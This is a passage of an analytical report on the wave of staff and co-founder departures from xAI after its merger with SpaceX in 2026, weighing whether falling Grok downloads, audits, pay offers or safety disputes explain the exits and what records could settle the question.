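| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | 10 February | Reported tension over model performance | The Next Web |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard | By mid-March | | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
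| Zihang Dai | | By mid-March | | The Decoder |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | 12 March | None given in his farewell post | Futurism |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pre-training | Late March | | The Next Web |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March | | The Next Web |

Farewell posts reliably show that someone has left, but they are weak evidence of why. A co-founder who still held shares had little to gain from publicly criticising the company a few months before it listed.

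Executive turnover was already high before SpaceX took over. In the year before the merger, xAI lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned in July 2025, and the company had not named a successor by February. The founders' exits came much faster after the merger.

### The count of more than 50

The Information's count of more than 50 exits since the merger combines resignations, firings and layoffs, and there is no public breakdown. It is therefore unclear whether most of these people left because they had lost confidence in xAI or had better offers, or because Musk decided to cut staff.

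It can also be hard to tell a resignation from a firing. In January 2026 Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). According to an OpenAI memo, Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and she fired him that Wednesday. OpenAI had been preparing for weeks to hire him. A count of exits could include this as a firing even though Zoph was already on his way out, and some of the 50 departures from xAI may be equally ambiguous.

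At least 58 people left in about 15 weeks. That total includes only the seven co-founders who left after the merger, not all 11 who have left. It excludes safety staff who left in December 2025, before the count began.

Earlier reports gave much smaller numbers. From public posts, Nolan counted at least six researchers, including Hang Gao, who had left in the weeks before 11 February, in addition to the co-founders. By mid-March, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left. The figures of six, 12 and 50 don't establish that departures accelerated, because the first covers only people who announced their exits and the second only senior engineers. Junior staff, and anyone who left quietly, could have been leaving at a steady rate all along.

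The figure of 50 also comes from unnamed sources, who could have missed some departures or included people whose work had little to do with Grok.

### Why the loss of pre-training staff matters

People left the teams working on coding, Grok's voice and world models, which are AI systems that predict how a scene or environment will change and are useful for video and robotics. People also left the pre-training team under Juntang Zhuang. Kroiss had led that team until March, so it appears to have changed leaders during the same weeks it was losing people.

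In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This produces a base model that can continue almost any text but isn't yet a good assistant. Other teams then train the base model to follow instructions, write code or hold a spoken conversation.

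Those teams build on the base model that pre-training produces. Losing five people from the voice team may only slow improvements to Grok's voice mode, but losing five from pre-training may make the next base model late or weaker, and the voice and coding teams will have to work with it. Later training can correct some of a base model's weaknesses, but it's a poor substitute for knowledge and skills the model should have learned in pre-training.

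Experience is also harder to gain in pre-training. A company can test a change to a chatbot's tone many times in a week, but it can afford very few full-size training runs. The team therefore tests ideas on small models and has to judge which results will hold in much larger ones. It also has to choose the mix of data and recognise early when a run is going wrong. Written records preserve part of that knowledge, and the company loses the rest when experienced people leave.

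Anthropic agreed in June to pay SpaceX roughly $3,850 a month for each processor. At that price, the computing for a training run on 100,000 processors would be worth $385 million a month, and an error that spoiled a week of training would waste about $90 million.

The company kept training models after the departures and released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in the summer. But people who left in the spring may have designed much of the work behind those releases, since planning for a large training run begins well before the run itself. Grok 5, due by the end of the year, should be a better test of whether the new team can do without them. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing their expertise from the effect of the far larger computing capacity SpaceX has built since.

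### Where they went

Of the 50 people who left, at least 11 joined Meta and at least seven joined Thinking Machines Lab. It isn't clear where most of the others went, and some may have left without a new job.

Meta had been recruiting AI researchers aggressively for a year. In June 2025 it created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and it reportedly offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep leading researchers. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that Meta removed about 600 roles from its AI research and infrastructure units in October 2025 and planned 8,000 layoffs from 20 May 2026, partly in recruiting and sales, to pay for its AI plans. Meta is unlikely to have hired 11 people from xAI while cutting other staff unless it thought they were good.

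Thinking Machines was also losing people. Of its original founding group, five had gone to Meta by April, three had returned to OpenAI, and one, Devendra Chaplot, had joined xAI in March. Andrew Tulloch's package at Meta was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years. At least seven people left xAI for Thinking Machines in the same season that Chaplot joined xAI.

At least 18 of the people who left went to two other ambitious AI laboratories, which weakens one version of the company's case, that it was mainly clearing out weak staff. Their new jobs don't prove that they resigned from xAI, because Meta could also have hired researchers whom Musk had dismissed.

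### How unusual the losses were

There is no known public figure for how many researchers and engineers worked on Grok in early 2026, so the share who left can't be calculated. The 50 exits, over about 15 weeks, would be 25% of a staff of 200 or 5% of a staff of 1,000.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%, but doesn't give the period. If those rates are annual, we can estimate how large xAI's staff would have to be for its losses to match OpenAI's. Suppose xAI started with N researchers and engineers, lost 50 of them in 15 weeks, and kept losing people at the same rate without replacing them. The share remaining after a year would be (1 − 50/N)^(52/15), which equals 0.67 when N is about 460. If xAI had fewer people than that, it was losing them faster than OpenAI.

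| If the retention figures cover | Staff at which xAI's losses match OpenAI's | Staff at which they match Google DeepMind's |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 460 | About 720 |
| Two years | About 890 | About 1,420 |

The comparison is rough because the pace of departures in the weeks after a merger may not last for a year, and xAI's count includes layoffs, which the other laboratories' figures may treat differently. Still, xAI would have needed a large technical staff for 50 exits to be normal by the standard of Google DeepMind, which was better at keeping its researchers.

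Smaller laboratories are in some ways a closer comparison. Thinking Machines lost Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz to OpenAI in a single week of January, and reports that week said two more researchers were leaving. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had already lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. Kahn and Goldman explain such losses partly by the start-ups' limited money and computing power. Those explanations fit xAI less well, because it had one of the world's largest AI data centres and a new owner preparing to sell shares.

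Losing founders was common among young AI companies, but Thinking Machines still had Murati as chief executive and John Schulman as chief scientist. At xAI, Musk was the only founder left, and he was also running several other companies. Seven of his co-founders left in the eight weeks after the merger, compared with four in the almost three years before it.

### Musk's rebuilding plan

Musk presented the exits as part of a reorganisation. At a staff meeting in February, he said some people were better suited to the early stage of a company than to later ones. On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", that he was rebuilding it, and that the "same thing happened with Tesla". xAI did not immediately answer Fortune's questions about the departures in February or March, so Musk's remarks are the closest thing to an official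 explanation.

The explanation fits the layoffs and firings, which were the company's choice, but it fits Pohlen's exit poorly. Companies seldom put someone in charge of a major project if they plan to let them go a few weeks later, and Macrohard stalled after Pohlen left. Musk may well have wanted a different team and still lost people he meant to keep.

Finding replacements was difficult enough that Musk went back to people xAI had once rejected. He said he and a colleague were looking through old job applications, and he apologised to the "many talented people" the company had turned down or never interviewed. The search may have turned up good researchers, but they would have needed time to learn how xAI trained its models.

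The best-known new hires were Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior figures from the coding company Cursor. They joined in March to work on coding, xAI's weakest area. Musk had admitted at a conference that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and xAI aimed to catch up by the middle of 2026. Chaplot, an experienced AI researcher, joined from Thinking Machines the same month. Reporters named only these three hires. Without a total for the others, we can't tell whether the technical staff shrank between February and May or whether new hires replaced the people who left.

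The Next Web compared the departures with those at Twitter, which lost about 80% of its workforce within months of Musk's purchase in 2022. It argued that his methods work well in hardware engineering and badly in research, where the best people have many other offers and little patience for instability. Twitter kept running with a fraction of its staff, which may have convinced Musk that he could also replace people quickly at xAI. But Twitter was a finished product that needed maintenance, while xAI had to keep producing better models to stay competitive.

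In March, a day after the last co-founder left, The Next Web concluded that no amount of money can rebuild a research culture once its creators have gone. That was too strong a claim to make so soon. SpaceXAI released two models over the following five months, so it could evidently still do research, although the releases don't show that the new team was as strong as the old one.

In mid-August, when SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Musk spoke to Cursor's whole staff for the first time. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) summarises The Information's account of the meeting, which was based on five unnamed insiders. Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind", unlike Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their industries. If the account is accurate, Musk himself judged that the plan to close the coding gap by mid-2026 had failed.

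By then he was trying to rebuild differently. xAI had hired two people from Cursor in March, and in August SpaceX acquired all of Cursor. An acquisition brings in a team that already works well together, which is hard to build one hire at a time. But this one doesn't directly replace the people who left pre-training, because Cursor was best known for its coding tool.

### The Grok Imagine layoffs of November 2026

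The largest known cut since May was to the team behind Grok Imagine, the feature that had brought Grok so many downloads in January. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported in November that SpaceX's AI group had laid off around 60 people, most of the team, within a week. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, added in a 13 November brief, *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, that the company kept a few people to run the tool, which remained open to users. According to people familiar with the decision, the group was putting its resources into AI coding tools and Grok Bot.

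More people lost their jobs in that one week than The Information had counted as leaving in the 15 weeks after the merger, excluding the co-founders. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the spring count included both people who quit and people the company dismissed, and it covered work on Grok's models in general. The November job losses came from a single decision about one product.

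The change of priorities makes commercial sense because making video takes a lot of computing power that SpaceX could rent out or use for Grok Bot, and January's surge in demand for image editing hadn't visibly raised revenue. The layoffs suggest that the company no longer expected images and video to be worth a large team of their own.

The departures could also affect safety. In the same month, the company told reporters that it adjusts Grok's protections against sexualised images as abusers change tactics. That work requires people who know how the image model behaves, and most of the Imagine team had left. Another group may handle the safeguards, but if the few who stayed have to do it while keeping the product running, the company could respond more slowly to new forms of abuse.

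The layoffs also provide limited evidence of the staff's size. If a single product team had more than 60 members in November, the AI group probably employed at least several hundred people by then. Cursor's staff joined in August, so the group may have been smaller in the spring. Still, the team's size makes it seem unlikely that the technical staff numbered only 200 in February, and therefore that a quarter of Grok's researchers and engineers had left by mid-May.

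## Whether falling downloads helped cause the departures

None of the former employees whom reporters quoted about leaving xAI blamed the fall in Grok's downloads. They complained about sexual content, weak safety work and a company that was always copying its rivals. Insiders also cited tight deadlines and exhaustion. An indirect link is still possible, because pressure to make Grok more popular may have contributed to some of these problems.

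### The reasons people gave

One source told The Information that Musk set unrealistic deadlines for training models and that the company neglected quality as a result. dev.ua's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has seen a massive exodus of staff*, a summary of that report, adds that a culture of "extreme work" drove some people to leave. Neither complaint concerns the number of people using Grok. Musk could have set the same deadlines to match rivals' models even if downloads had been rising.

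The long hours have some connection with Grok's popularity, but they started in 2025, when Grok was growing. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer that year, and that work regularly ran into nights and weekends. Musk began pressing for more use of Grok at that time. The Next Web reported that by March 2026 insiders were attributing the loss of senior engineers to burnout and Musk's management style.

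"Fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla also audited xAI and let several employees go, according to a Financial Times account summarised in Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). In that account, Musk pushed out co-founders because the coding division was doing badly. *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* (Curry, 2026) instead reports that Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang resigned after Musk criticised the results at a staff meeting. The accounts differ on who made the decision, but both attribute the departures to poor results in coding.

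Management changes continued in June, when Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink internet service, replaced Diego Pasini as head of the human data team, the hundreds of specialists who help train Grok (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026)).

Meta and Thinking Machines offered xAI staff substantial pay, and Anthropic hired at least two former xAI employees in 2026, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit*. These rivals wanted people who could build models, a skill that was valuable whether or not Grok was popular. A weak product may have made the offers more tempting, but no one who accepted one is known to have said so.

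Money could also have helped people leave without a new employer. SpaceX regularly lets staff sell vested shares, which they have already earned, in private sales. According to dev.ua, TechCrunch suggested that some people left to turn their shares into cash, or because the coming listing made them confident they soon could. This was TechCrunch's own inference and didn't come from anyone who had left. There is better evidence that the merger paid for new companies. The Decoder reports that several former employees used money from it to start their own. One of them, Vahid Kazemi, wrote that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring".

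Staff shares were gaining value on paper, so staff had less reason to sell quickly out of fear that Grok's decline would reduce that value. Investors valued xAI at about $230 billion in January, The Next Web (2026) reports, and the merger valued it at $250 billion a few weeks later. The combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion in February, and by late March SpaceX was considering a listing at $1.75 trillion.

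dev.ua reports that Juntang Zhuang, who led pre-training, left and that the core team shrank to a few people. Employees and others close to the company then questioned whether it was still committed to building advanced models. The earlier exits created this doubt, which may have led to more exits even if the number of people using Grok had not changed.

The agreement to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic added to the doubt. Krietzberg wrote in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* that xAI might be "waving the white flag" in the race to build the best models. Tejas Dessai, an analyst at the investment firm Global X, told Krietzberg that Musk was "doubling down on what is working", but that the model race might already be over. The agreement became public on 6 May, little more than a week before The Information counted more than 50 exits, so most of those people had probably left before the announcement,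 though some may have known about the talks.

Later events gave the doubters some support. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned in November that renting out computers might be more profitable than developing new AI.

### Whether the decline drove people out

Falling downloads are unlikely to have caused the first wave of exits, given the dates. On 5 February, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's market share was at a high. Within a week, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba had announced their exits, bringing the number of departed co-founders to six.

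xAI's own staff would have seen installs falling before outsiders did, perhaps by late January. Even so, Wu and Ba would have had to give up on a company they co-founded within two or three weeks of its most successful month for downloads. They more likely made up their minds earlier or in response to the merger.

Downloads fell early enough to have influenced the people who left in March or later, so what they and their colleagues said matters more. The closest to a complaint about Grok's standing comes from two anonymous former employees whom Field (2026) interviewed for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an article in The Verge. One said that xAI worked fast but never produced a clear advance over what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. The other said "Everything is a catch-up" and that the company avoided risky bets. Both were criticizing the technology's quality and originality,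 which can bother a researcher even when millions of people have just installed the model. Both had also left by mid-February, earlier than the people considered here.

Low use could also have led to departures through its effect on Musk. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated because Grok's AI companions had failed to attract the expected engagement. If that frustration contributed to the audits and dismissals, weak demand would have helped cause some departures even though those employees did not choose to leave.

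However, Nolan's article appeared on 11 February, so the disappointment came before most of the fall in downloads. The disappointment was with one feature that had never done as well as Musk hoped. The only reason given in accounts of the March dismissals is coding. Curry mentions that Grok had failed to catch on with users as ChatGPT and Gemini had, but connects the exits to the coding results.

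Pearl reports that Musk told Cursor's staff in August that "he wasn’t used to losing", in The Information's paraphrase. Pearl also describes the purchase of Cursor as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Musk was clearly unhappy about xAI's position, but Anthropic's lead over xAI was in coding tools and business customers, which the download figures for a consumer app barely measure.

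### Whether the exits damaged Grok

The departures after the merger began too late to have started the fall in downloads. Daily installs had probably begun to drop by the second half of January, and US downloads were lower in February than in January. Even Zhang, who oversaw image generation, left only after at least a month of falling downloads. Losing a researcher also affects an app only later, when a new model is late or disappointing.

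Macrohard, xAI's project for an AI office worker, is the clearest case of exits harming a product. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the loss of talent had stalled the project. But Macrohard was still under development and separate from the chatbot, so pausing it would not have stopped many people from installing the Grok app.

The departures could have done more harm from May onwards. Grok's daily users in the US fell by more than a quarter between April and July. US downloads grew in August, when Grok 4.6 came out, which suggests that a new model can bring people back. If the departures of pre-training staff delayed the summer's models, they may have prolonged the decline.

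Musk said on 25 May that a new model had finished its main training, so the smaller team could still complete a training run. It is uncertain whether that run finished late, which could only be determined from the schedule xAI had before the departures.

### The push for use and speed

Musk's drive to increase Grok's use could have caused both trends if it encouraged sexual content, which brought a short-lived rush of downloads and alienated staff. The earliest evidence for this predates the scandal.

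In early December 2025, about three weeks before image editing reached X, three senior people announced that they were leaving xAI. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report by Gold, names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led the safety team for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led post-training for Grok's personality and behaviour. Post-training follows pre-training and teaches a model how to answer people, including what to refuse.

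Between them, the three leaders oversaw how Grok learned to behave and how safe the finished product was. Siddiqui and colleagues write that a small group of senior leaders, including these three, was responsible for much of the work of preventing widespread harm. xAI's safety team was so small that replacing them from within would have been hard.

A source told Gold that Musk met with staff from several teams around the same time and "was really unhappy" about the restrictions on Grok Imagine. The source added that Musk had long objected to "over-censoring". Gold gives no reason for any of the three exits, so they may have had nothing to do with the dispute.

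X had also lost people who might have prevented the abuse. In November 2025 it laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to an article in The Information that Gold cites. X's own safety team had little or no control over what Grok posted in public. When the editing button launched, few people at either company still had the job of preventing such abuse.

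The December exits probably raised downloads at first, if they affected them at all, because stricter safeguards would have blocked many of the images that drew attention to Grok. But the exits weren't necessary for the scandal. One worker estimated that Grok was already carrying out most requests to undress people in the spring of 2025, when all three of those who left still worked there.

Field's first source, who left early in 2026, said that many colleagues were disillusioned by the focus on sexual material and the disregard for safety. The source called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the company had let the safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for things such as child abuse material.

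Field's second source said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Engineers put changes straight into the live product, and for a long time no person reviewed them. The first source said the company made many release decisions in a group chat that included all staff and Musk.

The two sources are anonymous and may hold grudges, but they agree with each other and with much of what Siddiqui and colleagues found from documents and other employees. They probably exaggerated on some points. Stark, Mu and Chen announced their own exits, which fits poorly with the claim that the company "let go" of its safety team, although it may have dismissed others. xAI also advertised new safety jobs after the scandal. Field points out that the organisation chart Musk published in February had no safety team, but the chart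 covered four product areas and might have left out a safety team even if one existed.

The conflict may have begun even earlier. In a lawsuit, former engineer Devin Kim claims that he repeatedly told his supervisors xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) and Mullick's *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (2026) both reported the case in June. They describe the same allegations, so the second doesn't corroborate the first. If Kim is right, xAI was losing staff over safety disputes while Grok's downloads were still rising.

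Staff outside the safety team were also uneasy. In spring 2025 xAI asked its human data staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing and sexual content. Some of them told Siddiqui and colleagues that the waiver made them think the company was now willing to produce whatever would attract and keep users.

In these accounts, people who worked at xAI connect the search for users with disillusionment among staff, which gives the idea of a common cause support that the other explanations lack. A common cause only partly explains the fall in downloads, however, because it doesn't account for why downloads were lower in April than in December.

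Pressure to work quickly might help explain that further loss. On 11 February, Musk told staff that "What matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Rushed work could have exhausted employees and produced weaker models, leading users to switch to other chatbots. But the claim that deadlines harmed quality comes from one unnamed source, and there is no direct evidence that users left Grok because of poor quality.

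A common cause also doesn't explain many of the exits, such as those of people whom managers dismissed over coding or who wanted to start a company. None of the seven co-founders who left after the merger is known to have publicly objected to sexual content.

### Exits that would have happened anyway

Some of xAI's researchers would surely have left that spring even if Grok's downloads had been rising. Musk's companies lose people even when their products are doing well. Wayt writes in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he tends to fire people or make them miserable enough to quit. Other AI companies were losing staff too. According to The Next Web, Meta hired people from Thinking Machines after Mira Murati refused a reported $1 billion offer for the company.

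Usual turnover can't account for the co-founders' departures, though. Before the merger, four co-founders left in roughly 35 months. At that rate, about 0.2 would leave in eight weeks (4 ÷ 35 × 1.84 months), but seven did. The merger, the audits and the approach of the share sale all fell in February and March, and Field notes that people often leave a company after a merger.

These events can explain the departures even if falling downloads played no part in them. Downloads fell for other reasons, and on this view the two trends overlapped because the image-editing craze happened to end around the time SpaceX bought xAI.

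The share sale also affected when the public heard about the departures and the falling downloads. SpaceX was about to publish its prospectus, so journalists had good reason in May to examine every part of the AI business. Krietzberg discussed the downloads and the Anthropic agreement in the same piece. Readers learned about both trends at almost the same time, though the safety leaders had left five months earlier and downloads had been falling for about three months.

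### Downloads and exits month by month

| Month | Downloads of the Grok app | Known exits | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 11 million worldwide | Stark, Mu and Chen, from safety and model behaviour | Mordi; Gold |
| January 2026 | Over 20 million worldwide | Co-founder Greg Yang | Social Media Today; Nolan |
| February | Down in the US | Co-founders Wu and Ba; several other researchers, some perhaps in late January | Apptopia; Nolan |
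| March | Down 13% in the US | Co-founders Zhang, Kroiss and Nordeen; Dai and Pohlen by mid-month | Apptopia; The Next Web |
| April | About 8.3 million worldwide | No monthly figure | Social Media Today |
| May | No growth in the US | No monthly figure; the total since the merger passed 50 by mid-May | Apptopia; The Information |

One co-founder left in January, two or three in February, and four or five in March, depending on when Pohlen left. Downloads fell over the same period. Departures would be expected to rise like this if the decline were driving people out, but three months is very little data. Three different numbers placed in random order would form a rising sequence one time in six.

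Even with a longer series, it would be hard to tell whether falling downloads contributed to the departures, because many other things also changed steadily during those months. The listing came closer, the new managers had more time to audit teams, and each departure gave those who remained another reason to leave. Any of these would correlate with the departures as well as downloads do.

The months before and after the departures don't support the claim that falling downloads helped cause them. Downloads were lower in December than in January, but no co-founder is known to have left in December. Musk was the only co-founder remaining in April and May, so the lack of departures in those months isn't evidence about morale.

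The monthly comparison omits most of the 50 other researchers and engineers because The Information published a total without dates. It overrepresents people who announced their exits on X, who tend to be senior. The downloads column is also inconsistent, mixing two firms' worldwide estimates with changes in the US alone.

### Records that could settle the question

SpaceX's personnel records could explain much of why people left, especially a list of exit dates by team that separated resignations from firings and layoffs. If falling downloads led people to leave, resignations should have risen soon after the drop, first among those working on the consumer app, and less among those building coding tools. If the audits were responsible, dismissals should cluster around the dates when managers from SpaceX and Tesla reviewed each team.

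The dates of the private share sales would also help, since a burst of resignations just after people could sell would favour money as the explanation. The dates of offers from Meta and Thinking Machines would show whether people had looked for new jobs or recruiters had approached them first. The number of staff on each team would show which teams lost an unusual share.

The reasons for the departures are harder to establish than the dates, because people often give a polite answer when they resign. Confidential interviews some months later would be more reliable, especially if the interviewer asked separately about Grok's popularity and the quality of its models, because former employees have complained about the models' quality but not about Grok's popularity.

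Measuring how the exits affected Grok would require xAI's training and release schedules from before February, along with weekly downloads by country. If models came out on time, the exits probably did little to prolong the decline. If they were late, records of each delay might show whether the cause was a staff shortage, a technical failure or a decision to use the computers for something else.
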